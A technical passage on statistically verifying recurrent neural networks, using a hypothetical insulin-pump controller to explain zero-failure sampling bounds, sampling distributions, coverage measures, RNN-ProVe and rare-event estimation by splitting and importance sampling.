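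The Bayesian calculation does not depend on why the engineers stopped sampling. However, if p is slightly above 10⁻⁴, a team that keeps sampling until the calculation gives a 99% probability that p is below 10⁻⁴ will reach that figure more than 1% of the time. Engineers who need to limit false claims in the long run should therefore use a confidence sequence if they plan to check the results before sampling ends.

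### How engineers get the number wrong

Counting steps instead of days makes a test look much larger than it was. The steps of one day are not independent, because they share a patient and a hidden state, so 160 days without a failure count as 160 samples and support a limit of only 2.8%. A team that treats each of the 46,080 steps in those days as an independent sample might claim a limit of 10⁻⁴. A reviewer can catch the error by counting how often the simulator restarted with new random inputs.

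Whole test cases can also depend on each other. The 604 translation cases came from four language models. If every requirement went to all four, there were only 151 different requirements. If the models also tend to fail on the same ones, the limit could be as high as 2% instead of 0.5%.

Another mistake is to decide when to stop based on the results so far. Suppose the engineers plan 46,050 days, find one violation and extend the test to 66,400 days, the number the table above gives for one violation. If they find a second, they extend to 84,100, and if they find a third, to 100,500. A pump with p = 10⁻⁴ now has four chances to pass, so its overall probability of passing is 2.4% instead of 1%.

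Some tools build in this mistake by recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this is unsound even with the Clopper–Pearson interval, and that of the ten tools that set the number of runs automatically, only two use a sound method by default. To test a stopping rule, the engineers can replace the pump with a random number generator that produces violations with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, repeat the procedure a few thousand times and count how often the result is a pass. A reviewer can also compare the final number of runs with the number in the original plan.

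Testing many properties raises the chance that at least one claim is false. Suppose engineers test 20 properties on separate samples of 46,050 days and certify each one that shows no violation. If all 20 have a violation probability just above 10⁻⁴, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. Using δ/20 for each property keeps the chance of any false claim to at most δ, but raises the sample to about 76,000 days per property. This works even when the properties share the same runs, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the separate chances. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of models based on the wiring of brains, uses Holm's correction, which is less strict because it divides δ by a smaller number after each successful claim.

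The engineers can avoid the correction if the pump has to satisfy all 20 properties to pass. They then count a day as a violation if the pump violates any property that day, and 46,050 days without a violation bound the daily probability of one at 10⁻⁴. Curcio and colleagues combine all their safety constraints and a performance target in a single test in this way. To notice a missing correction, a reviewer needs to know how many properties the engineers tested, including any they left out of the report.

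Retraining after a failed test creates the same problem, even if the engineers draw new days each time. If they keep producing networks with p just above 10⁻⁴ and test each on 46,050 new days, they have an even chance of a clean sample by the 69th attempt. They can prevent this by halving δ for each new attempt, starting with δ/2 for the first. The first test then needs about 53,000 clean days and the tenth about 115,000. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this rule when their algorithm compares one network with a series of automata.

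Curcio and colleagues retrain a controller on the scenarios where it failed and then test it again, using the same ε and δ in every round. Their proof covers only a single test, so after ten rounds the chance of having certified a bad controller could in principle be close to 10%. In practice, their test seems strict enough to keep that chance much lower. They report that a controller has to pass well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row, and one that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass 1,000 with a probability of only 0.004%. Even over 200 rounds, the total chance of certifying such a controller would stay below 1%.

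A final sample with no failures doesn't reveal earlier failures, so a reviewer has to check the record of all tests. It should show how many networks the engineers tested and whether they finalized the weights before generating the test days. *ApproxBrain* keeps a separate test set that it doesn't use to search for candidates or to decide when to stop searching.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

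These formulas do not include the number of weights, hidden units or inputs, because each run counts only as clean or as a violation, and the probability of n clean runs depends only on p and n. A record of 46,050 clean days therefore supports the same limit whether the network is the pump's small one or has a billion weights, and whether the sensor reports every five minutes or every minute.

Larger networks take longer to run. The test's 13.3 million steps take under four hours at one millisecond per step, but 153 days at one second per step. Splitting the work among several machines shortens the test.

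A small p can also mean a huge number of failures when the input space is large. If all of the roughly 10⁷³⁶ possible sequences of readings were equally likely, a pump with p = 10⁻⁴ would break its rule on about 10⁷³² of them. The engineers cannot learn from a clean sample which sequences those are, and someone who deliberately searched for a harmful one could still find it.

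## Choosing which sequences or hidden states to draw

The value of p depends on the distribution, so the 46,050 clean days give an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on p only for the distribution that produced them. The engineers can draw recorded days, simulated days or random variations of one day, or they can draw hidden states directly.

| What the engineers draw | What p means | What p leaves out |
|---|---|---|
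| Recorded days | The chance of a violation when the network receives the readings of a random recorded day | The effect of the network's own doses on later readings |
| Simulated days, with the network setting the doses | The chance of a violation on a random simulated day | Anything the simulator does not model |
| Random variations of one day | The chance that random noise on that day causes a violation | All other days |
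| Hidden states | The share of hidden states from which the next step breaks the rule | How often each hidden state occurs |

### Recorded days and simulated days

Some other controller was setting the insulin doses when the days in an archive were recorded. If that controller was cautious, the archive contains few spells of low glucose. A new network that tends to give too much insulin after meals would cause many such spells in use and then have to handle them, but it can pass a test on the archive with its response to prolonged low glucose mostly untested. Recorded sequences are more suitable for a network whose outputs do not affect its later inputs, such as one that only sounds an alarm.

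An archive also limits how much the engineers can learn. If it holds 3,000 days, most of 46,050 random draws will repeat days already tested. Running each day once gives the exact share of violations in the archive. If all 3,000 runs are clean and the days are an independent sample of real use, the 99% upper limit on p for real use is 0.15%. If the days come from 100 patients with 30 days each, and each patient's days tend to pass or fail together, the limit could be as high as 4.5%.

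A simulator lets the network's doses affect the later readings, but p then depends on how well the simulator matches real patients. If, with this network in control, the simulated and real probabilities of any set of days differ by at most d, the real violation probability is at most the simulated one plus d. For example, if the sensor comes loose on 1% of real days and the simulator never models this, 46,050 simulated days without a violation are still consistent with a real p of about 1.01%. To reduce the 1%, the engineers have to add loose sensors to the simulator, because simulating more days doesn't change it.

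### Random variations of one day

Engineers who want to know whether sensor noise could cause a violation can perturb one recorded day many times. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to LSTM classifiers. It alters training examples, keeps only the altered inputs within a chosen distance of the original, and checks whether the network still assigns the same class.

For the pump, the engineers might add a random whole number between −5 and 5 to each of the day's 288 readings. If 46,050 sequences generated this way all pass, the engineers can be 99% confident that such noise causes a violation on that day with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. This bound doesn't apply to other days.

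It also gives little information about a sensor that reads 3 too high all day, although every one of those errors is within the permitted range. Independent errors mostly cancel, so their average over the day is more than 0.6 away from zero in only about 0.1% of the variations. Constand independent errors can therefore affect a recurrent network very differently. The toy network with weights of 1 adds up its inputs as long as the hidden state stays positive. After 288 steps, independent errors typically shift its hidden state by about 54, while a constant error of 3 shifts it by 864. To test for a badly calibrated sensor, the engineers should draw one error that lasts all day and add the independent noise to it.

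The failure rate reported by a tool that searches for failures is not an estimate of p. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) compares its own search with testRNN's on networks that read images of handwritten digits row by row. Of 2,000 images altered by testRNN's random mutation, 26 (1.3%) changed the network's answer, and of 2,000 altered by its targeted mutation, 63 (3.15%) did. RNN-Test uses gradients to find changes to the input that make the hidden states inconsistent with one another, and it found a misclassified variation for 348 of 500 images (69.6%). The two tools ran on separately trained networks, but most of the gap probably comes from the search method. None of these percentages is the chance that a smudge or a faulty scanner would cause an error, because neither tool draws its changes from a distribution of real noise.

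### Long sequences are easy to miss

A simulated day always has 288 steps, but many recurrent networks accept inputs of any length, and for these the generator must also draw a length. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw random strings with a generator that stops before each letter with a fixed probability q and otherwise adds a random letter. By default, all letters are equally likely. A string of n letters therefore has probability (1 − q)ⁿ × q times the product of its letters' probabilities, and the average length is 1/q − 1.

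With a stopping chance of 1%, the average string has 99 letters, and only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%, of strings reach 500 letters. A network that fails on every string of 757 letters or more, and on no shorter string, has a failure probability p just under 5 × 10⁻⁴, the tolerance that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use. The claim "p is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴" can therefore be true of a network that always fails on long inputs.

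Errors in the hidden state can also grow over long inputs. An error that grows by 1% per step becomes 2.7 times as large after 99 steps, but 145 times as large after 500. Engineers would need about seven million draws from this generator to get 46,050 strings of at least 500 letters. They can avoid this by generating the first 500 letters without allowing a stop, then letting the generator continue as usual. Because the chance of stopping is the same at every step, this gives exactly the same distribution as drawing strings normally and keeping those that reach 500 letters. The engineers can then report separate limits for long and short strings.

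The choice of letters matters too. If the pump's engineers drew every reading uniformly between 40 and 400, consecutive readings would differ by about 120 on average, which does not happen in a patient. The hidden states would be just as unrealistic, even though about 14% of days would contain three low readings in a row and so seem useful for testing the rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a distribution that somehow accounts for both the network and the property.

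### Why coverage gives no limit on p

Software testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have executed. The simplest similar measure for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold in at least one test. It works poorly for recurrent networks. RNN-Test treats each time step in each layer of a language model as one neuron, which gives only 20 neurons, and at most four inputs were enough to cover them all. When Guo, Zhao and colleagues used neuron coverage alone to guide their search on this model, they found no adversarial inputs (slightly altered inputs that make the model perform worse). When they used coverage of the hidden states, they found adversarial inputs for about 95% of the test inputs.

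The measures designed for recurrent networks track the hidden state in various ways:

- testRNN counts the time steps at which the hidden state has changed by more than a threshold in at least one test (cell coverage) and those at which the gate that controls forgetting has exceeded one (gate coverage). It also counts patterns in how the hidden state develops over a chosen range of steps (sequence coverage). A later guide to the tool, *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), lists four measures under different names: temporal, neuron, boundary and stepwise coverage.
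- RNN-Test counts how many components of the hidden state have been the largest in their vector. For LSTM networks, it also divides the range of the cell state into five sections and measures how many values fall into each.
- Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, compress the hidden states to a few dimensions and lay a grid over them. They then measure how many of the grid cells that the training data reached are also reached by the tests, and how many of the moves between cells. Another of their measures covers cells just outside the region that the training data reached.

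All of these coverage measures depend on choices unrelated to how often the network fails. Du and colleagues measured the coverage of one set of speech recordings on three grids. The recordings covered 67.9% of the cells with three dimensions and ten intervals on each, 13.7% with six dimensions and ten intervals, and 1.7% with six dimensions and 20 intervals. On a coarse grid for a digit classifier, adding images made to fool the network left cell coverage at 85.7% but raised coverage of the moves between cells from 57% to 85%.

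Even with a perfect grid, coverage would not give a limit on p. Suppose the engineers divide the range of one component of the pump's hidden state into ten intervals, and the network breaks its rule whenever that component exceeds 0.95. A test day on which the component reaches 0.92 covers the top interval without a violation. The engineers can cover all ten intervals with a few well-chosen days and see no violation, whether the component exceeds 0.95 on one real day in a million or on every real day. This is because a cell counts as covered after one visit, regardless of how often the network visits it in use or what happens elsewhere in the cell. By contrast, 46,050 days drawn from a stated distribution without a violation limit p to 10⁻⁴, whether they cover 2% of the cells or all of them.

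The evidence is mixed on whether higher coverage goes along with finding more errors. Guo, Zhao and colleagues found only weak or negative correlations between coverage and performance on three models. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) count 19 empirical studies on the subject in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They report that Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage of neuron outputs and error rates on natural inputs, while Yan and colleagues found one between error detection and a measure of how unusual the test inputs are.

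Coverage is more useful for directing a search. Du and colleagues report that their guided search generated three times as many adversarial inputs as random testing. Engineers who find violations this way still need a separate random sample to estimate p.

### Drawing hidden states directly

The engineers could test how the pump handles a third low reading by simulating whole days and waiting for two low readings in a row. Picking a hidden state, feeding in a low reading and checking the next dose is much faster, because it takes one step instead of hundreds. But most vectors of 16 numbers are not feasible hidden states, and the network's behavior from an infeasible state is irrelevant to patients.

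Marzari and Marchesini try to remove the impossible ones. Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

1. While the agent learns its task, RNN-ProVe records its hidden states together with the situation in which each occurred, such as a position on the grid. The training encourages exploration, so the records include histories that a well-trained agent would seldom choose.
2. A small neural network learns to classify pairs of situation and hidden state as feasible or infeasible. It has two hidden layers of 64 units.
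3. For each situation that the user wants to check, RNN-ProVe draws candidates from the whole space of possible vectors, filters them with the classifier and runs the agent for one step from each accepted state to see whether it chooses a forbidden action.

In the navigation task, a forbidden action is one that leads to a collision. Marzari and Marchesini compared RNN-ProVe with random sampling without the classifier and with a baseline adapted from a formal verifier, which calculates the share instead of sampling it. RNN-ProVe and unfiltered sampling each used one million candidates:

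| Grid | Size of hidden state | Baseline | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | RNN-ProVe's stated error at 99% confidence | Baseline time | RNN-ProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 points | 223 s | 0.027 s |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 1,051 s | 0.021 s |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | none within 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 points | over 2,700 s | 0.022 s |

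Without the classifier, sampling overstated the violation rate on the smallest grid by a factor of more than 16. The classifier accepted 127,359 of the million candidate states, about one in eight. The unfiltered rate was 23.87%, so about 27% of the rejected states must have led to a forbidden action. The agent's training had not discouraged collisions in these states because it had never had to act from them.

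RNN-ProVe was about 8,000 times faster than the baseline on the 4 × 4 grid and about 50,000 times faster on the 8 × 8 grid. Its times are too short to include training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes over the recorded data, but one classifier can be reused for many checks.

The agreement with the baseline is good evidence for RNN-ProVe on the 4 × 4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible states exactly. The baseline gave 1.44% with the exact set and 1.43% with the classifier, so the classifier's mistakes hardly mattered. On the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement supports only the sampling step, and on the 16 × 16 grid there is nothing to compare with.

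RNN-ProVe also covers a task in which two agents push a box together, with rates of 1.18% on a smaller grid and 1.73% on a larger one. Each rate is for whichever agent does worse, so the chance that at least one agent fails could be up to twice as high.

### What the stated error covers

The stated error is ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver. Here ê is the classifier's error rate on recorded examples kept out of its training, ε_clf allows for the limited number of those examples, and ε_ver allows for the limited number of accepted hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini calculate ε_clf and ε_ver from Hoeffding's inequality. Their theorem is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value.

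On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of the held-out examples, and the two allowances add 0.97 points, for a total of 2.61 points. The estimate of 0.79% is therefore compatible with any true value from 0 to 3.4%. Drawing more hidden states would not narrow this range much, because the classifier accounts for 1.64 of the 2.61 points.

The theorem does not justify these margins. Marzari and Marchesini do not discuss the problem, but it follows from their proof and counts. The theorem concerns the volume of violating feasible states as a share of the whole space of vectors, while the estimate is a share of the accepted states. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the candidates, and 13.37% of those led to a violation, which is about 1.5% of all candidates. The two shares differ by almost 12 points, but the theorem allows a difference of only 1.05.

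The natural fix is to make the theorem about the share of feasible states that lead to a violation, but a small classifier error can then have a large effect. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share e of all candidates and accepts a share a. In the worst case, every mislabelled candidate is an infeasible state that the classifier accepts and that leads to a violation, which makes the estimate too high by up to e/a. On the 4 × 4 grid, an error rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 mislabelled states in a million. If the classifier accepted them all, they would make up about 4% of the accepted states, which is four times the stated error.

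Dividing ê + ε_clf by the acceptance rate gives a corrected margin of 4.5 points on the 4 × 4 grid, 5.3 on the 8 × 8 grid and 17 on the 16 × 16 grid. The upper bound for the largest grid would then be 18% instead of 3.4%. These margins are worst cases, which a guarantee has to cover, although the comparison on the 4 × 4 grid suggests that the real error there was much smaller.

Even the corrected margins are valid only if the held-out examples have the same distribution as the candidates, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the classifier's error rate only on the kind of data used to measure it. Marzari and Marchesini held back 20% of their dataset, but they do not say where its infeasible examples came from. If these were random vectors, the measured error might apply to random candidates, provided that the dataset mixed feasible and infeasible examples in the same proportion as the candidates.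 If they were hidden states recorded at other positions on the grid, the classifier might separate them from the feasible states almost perfectly and still accept many random vectors that resemble no recorded state. The held-out error could not then be used to estimate how many of the accepted candidates were feasible.

The accepted candidates are "feasible" only in a loose sense. The tasks have finitely many observations and actions, so an agent that starts from a fixed hidden state can have only finitely many histories of any given length. Each history leads to one hidden state, so the feasible states are separate points with no volume, and a random draw would almost never hit one exactly. The accepted candidates must therefore be vectors close to feasible states, and the classifier determines what counts as close. The network's weights also changed during training, so the final network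 may be unable to reproduce some of the hidden states recorded early on.

Marzari and Marchesini state several limitations of RNN-ProVe. It handles only discrete situations, actions and observations, so engineers would have to divide a continuous quantity, such as the amount of insulin in a patient's blood, into steps. For very small problems, they consider it better to list all histories. Very rare violations require a small ε and therefore very many samples. The results also depend on the accuracy of the classifier and on how thoroughly the agent explored during training.

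The engineers can avoid the classifier by collecting hidden states from new runs of the finished network. They simulate days, and on each day that contains two low readings in a row, they pick one such moment at random and save the hidden state and the latest dose. They then try each of the 30 possible low readings as the next input and count a saved state as a violation if any of these raises the dose. Every saved state is feasible because a simulated history produced it, and common histories count for more than rare ones. With one state per day, the samples are independent, so the zero-failure bound applies. The drawback is that if 4% of days contain two low readings in a row, the engineers have to simulate about 1.15 million days to collect 46,050 hidden states.

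## Estimating violations too rare for plain sampling

The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on p when no violations are observed, but estimating p itself requires observing some. In n independent runs, the typical relative error of the observed share of violations is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small. Because np is the expected number of violations, an error of 10% requires about 100 violations, which at p = 10⁻⁶ means 10⁸ runs. At one millisecond per step, the pump's network would take 333 days to process 100 million simulated days, and halving the error would take four times as long.

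*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* points out that a classifier's failure rate over all its test data is usually large enough to estimate by plain sampling, because a few fragile inputs account for most of it. The failure rate under random variations of a single input, such as one recorded day, can be far smaller.

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates the two main families of methods for rare events, splitting and importance sampling, to the 1950s.

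### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of moderately rare ones. It requires a score that rises as a run comes closer to a violation. For the pump, the engineers could compute at each step how far each of the last three readings lies below 70 and how far the dose has risen, in hundredths of a unit. The smallest of these four margins is the step's score, and the highest step score is the day's score, which is positive exactly when the day contains a violation. The five-step example with readings of 66, 65 and 64 and a rise of 0.1 units scores 4.

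The method then works as follows:

1. Draw N random days and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other days and copy the survivors at random until there are N days again.
4. Alter each copy many times in small random moves. For the pump, a move redraws a few of the random numbers behind the patient's meals and the sensor noise and simulates the day again. The engineers keep the new day if its score still reaches the threshold, and otherwise go back to the old one.
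5. Set a higher threshold from the new scores, and repeat until the threshold marks a violation.

The moves turn identical copies into different days, all drawn from the days that reach the threshold. The violation probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(violation given s ≥ L_(K−1))

Here s is the score, L₁, L₂ and so on are the thresholds, and K is the number of levels. If each of six levels has a conditional probability of 0.1, then p = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶, but the engineers never have to estimate a probability smaller than 0.1 at any one level.

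If all the samples were independent, the squared relative error would be 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N at each level and about 54/N for the product of all six. A relative error of 10% would then require N = 5,400, or 32,400 simulated days in total. But each move requires simulating another day. With 100 moves per copy, the five rounds of moves take 2.7 million days, about 1/37 of what plain sampling needs. With 1,000 moves per copy, they take 27 million days, just over a quarter of what plain sampling needs. The advantage grows as violations become rarer. At p = 10⁻¹², splitting with 1,000 moves per copy needs about 120 million days, while plain sampling needs 10¹⁴.

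### Splitting applied to neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues introduced multilevel splitting to neural network verification in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They kept the top 10% of samples at each level and mostly used 10,000 samples with 1,000 moves each.

"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" first tests splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification to establish that 172 of its 500 properties can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The two methods agreed closely wherever violations were common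 enough for plain sampling to estimate them well.

Webb and colleagues also estimated how often random changes to the pixels alter an image classifier's answer. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while plain sampling took about an hour. Images with about four times as many inputs needed more moves to reach the same accuracy.

All these networks were feedforward. The method also applies to recurrent networks, since it only requires running the network and computing a score, but the moves may work less well on them. A small change to the pump's readings at breakfast affects the hidden state and the doses for the rest of the day, so many moves might lower the score and be wasted.

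For sequences, the engineers can instead copy runs partway through. When a simulated day reaches a threshold at step 150, they save the network's hidden state, the patient's state and the checker's memory, then continue several copies with fresh random numbers. This method needs no moves, and all its hidden states are feasible. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses a method from this family to estimate the chance that a system enters a failure state within a fixed horizon.

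*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. The method periodically shifts the sampling budget toward partial texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, based on the language model's internal representations. The pump's engineers could likewise base the score on the hidden state, so that the score reflects an old error before that error affects a dose.

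*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works on a language model's activations (the vectors inside it) instead of its input text. It covers events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Applied to the pump, this approach would leave open whether some real input produces each vector, as Marzari and Marchesini's method does.

### Why an estimate of zero proves nothing

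If violations are impossible, the thresholds never reach the level of a violation, so splitting would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and return zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

An estimate of zero can mean that p is extremely small, or that the method moved its samples toward the wrong days. Suppose the pump often comes close to raising the dose after long spells of low glucose but never does, while a fault in the hidden state causes a sudden forbidden rise on one day in 100,000. With N = 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the initial days contains a violation. The early levels then keep the days with long spells, and small moves may never turn one of these into a day when the fault causes a rise. In that case the running estimate falls toward zero although p is 10⁻⁵. A positive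 estimate is more informative, because the method has found at least one violation.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, tried to bound this error. Their method keeps a small number of samples N, typically two. Each iteration removes the lowest-scoring sample, replaces it with an altered copy of another, and multiplies the estimate of p by 1 − 1/N, which halves it when N is two. The copy must score higher than the sample it replaces. If no violation appears within a fixed number of iterations, the method certifies the network. With two samples, 167 iterations are enough to keep the chance of certifying a network whose p exceeds 10⁻³⁰ to at most 1%.

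The 1% holds for this finite number of iterations only if each replacement is drawn independently from all the inputs that score high enough. When the replacements are altered copies instead, Tit and colleagues prove the 1% only in the limit of infinitely many moves per replacement.

Tit and colleagues checked 225 combinations of network and property from a collision-avoidance system for drones, using a probability limit of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 40 moves per replacement. The method certified all 107 cases that a formal verifier had proved, but also nine in which the property was false. They attribute these nine to violation probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁰ and note that ten repetitions gave identical decisions, but a sampler that always gets stuck in the same place would also repeat its decisions. The networks have five inputs, so a roughly cubic region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span only 10⁻¹⁰ of the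 permitted range of each input. It seems more likely that the moves missed larger regions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, q, under which violations are more common. Each violation gets a weight equal to the run's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs is an unbiased estimate of p, provided that q can produce every run that contains a violation.

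Suppose the simulated patient skips lunch on 1% of days, and the pump breaks its rule on one in 10,000 of those days and never on others, so p = 10⁻⁶. If the engineers make the patient skip lunch on half of all days, each day without lunch gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Violations become 50 times as common, and estimating p with an error of 10% takes two million simulated days instead of 100 million.

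The best possible q would draw only runs with violations, in their original proportions. As *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) notes, every weight would then equal p and the estimate would have no error. But engineers would already have to know p to construct this q.

Long sequences make importance sampling difficult because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the engineers shift normally distributed sensor noise by 0.31 standard deviations at every step. The average squared weight is about 1.1 for a single step, but for a run of 288 independent steps it is 1.1²⁸⁸, or about 8 × 10¹¹, so a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Even estimating the average weight, which is always 1, to within 10% would take about 8 × 10¹³ simulated runs.

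Large weights do not affect the estimate if runs with violations never receive them. If the pump breaks its rule only when the day's average sensor error is very high, the shift makes violating days more common and gives them small weights. The estimate fails if a violation can also occur on a day when the errors are in the opposite direction, because such a day is almost never drawn from q and has a huge weight when it is. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that most driving tests based on importance sampling therefore use only short segments of traffic.

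### Choosing a better distribution

One remedy is to change the distribution only at the few steps where it matters. The unchanged steps each have a weight of 1, so altering five of the pump's 288 steps would give an average squared weight of 1.1⁵, or 1.6. Feng, Yan and colleagues trained simulated drivers to drive normally except for occasional dangerous manoeuvres (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021). They report that this greatly reduced the test distance without biasing the estimate. A later version that learns only from safety-critical moments made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

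Finding the critical steps is harder for a recurrent network. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a state as critical if its estimated value, which reflects the chance of a crash, is above zero. For the pump, a noisy reading at breakfast could be critical because it disturbs the hidden state, even if the violation comes at midnight. If the engineers overlook that step, the estimate remains unbiased but violations remain rare.

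The cross-entropy method finds q automatically. The engineers draw runs, keep those that come closest to a violation, fit q to them, and repeat with a stricter cut-off until violations are common. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to sequential decisions.

Fitting q to the violations found so far can make the estimate miss others. Suppose the pump breaks its rule when a patient's sensitivity to insulin is at least 5 standard deviations above average or at least 4 below. If sensitivity is normally distributed, p is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers who know only about the high side might centre q at +5. After 10,000 runs, they would estimate p at about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of only 2.4%. The true value is more than 100 times higher, but they could not tell this from their data, because under q the chance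 of drawing a patient at least 4 standard deviations below average is about 10⁻¹⁹.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result and demonstrates it on a problem with two violating regions. A simple cross-entropy method found only one region and gave about half the true probability, though its apparent error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A more flexible q that could cover both regions performed well. In a test with three regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) finds that a thin-tailed distribution misses the third, and uses a heavier-tailed one instead.

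The same issue arises with language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) creates q by changing the model's weights to make the rare event more frequent, and it emphasizes that q must also cover the different texts that contribute to the event's probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most prompts, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimates of harmful output as 10,000 plain samples. However, 10,000 plain samples cannot confirm a probability far below 10⁻⁴, so the comparison doesn't test the method on rarer events.

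Control variates avoid the weights because the samples still come from the original distribution. Subtracting a correction that averages zero and is correlated with the result reduces the noise. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gets the correction from a classifier, and the estimate remains unbiased however poor the classifier is.

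### Estimates and guarantees

An estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ with a small apparent error does not guarantee that p is below 10⁻⁶. The methods differ in what they can guarantee after a finite number of runs:

| Method | Guarantee after finitely many runs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Limits on p | Independent runs |
| Splitting | Limits on p in the idealized version, only asymptotic with real moves | Each new sample is an independent draw above the threshold |
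| Importance sampling with unlimited weights | None in general, because the usual error estimate is asymptotic | q draws every important kind of violation often enough |
| Importance sampling with capped weights | Limits on p | The cap is known |
| Search for violations | None | |

The engineers can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half of the days from the original distribution and half from q. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the failure probability with a stated confidence. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* divides the procedure into finding the likely failure region, targeting it and then certifying. But if q misses some violations completely, only the days drawn from the original distribution can reveal them. Ruling out a missed region with a probability of 10⁻⁶ at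 99% confidence would require about 4.6 million of those days, or 9.2 million days in total.

No sampling method can reduce the number of runs needed without some knowledge of where violations occur. Suppose the violating days have a total probability of one in a million and could be anywhere. However the engineers choose the next day to test, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a violating day, so they still need about 4.6 million runs. A method that needs only a few thousand must assume something about the violations, and its guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

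Arief and colleagues say an estimator has an efficiency certificate if the number of runs it needs for a given relative error grows only polynomially in log(1/p), where p is the probability of a violation. Plain sampling needs a number proportional to 1/p. Their method, Deep-PrAE, has a weaker certificate, which requires only that the estimate is not too low. It trains a classifier to draw a boundary around all violations, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that an input falls inside. Because the boundary may also enclose safe inputs, the result is an upper limit on p.

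The Deep-PrAE paper tests its method on a simulated car that follows another for 60 seconds, while the front car changes its acceleration at random every four seconds. It calculates that 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds are enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

The guarantee requires normally distributed inputs and a property called orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that any input more extreme than one that causes a violation also causes a violation. This property is plausible for a front car that brakes harder and harder. It may not hold for the pump, because the network might raise the dose when readings stay at 65 and cut it when they stay at 45, which could make a more extreme day safer. The engineers would have to rule this out before using the guarantee.

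When the engineers have no such assumption, they can at least test their estimator on an easier problem. They could change the pump's rule to forbid any rise after a single low reading. The pump would probably break this rule more often, so they could compare the rare-event estimate with one from plain sampling. Agreement would show that the score and the moves work on similar days, but the original rule could still have a region of violations that the changed rule lacks.

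### Searching for a violation

Engineers who want to know whether a violation is possible can search for one by optimization. If the network and the score are differentiable, they can use the gradient to change all 288 readings at once, each in the direction that raises the score.

The toy network with weights of 1 adds up its inputs, so the gradient for every reading is positive. If each reading may be off by up to 5, a search that follows the gradient pushes all of them up by 5 and shifts the final hidden state by 1,440. Suppose the violation occurs at a shift of 864, which takes an average error of 3. With independent errors drawn uniformly from the whole numbers between −5 and 5, the chance of reaching that shift is below 10⁻⁶², so no feasible number of random draws would find the violation. The search finds it within a few steps.

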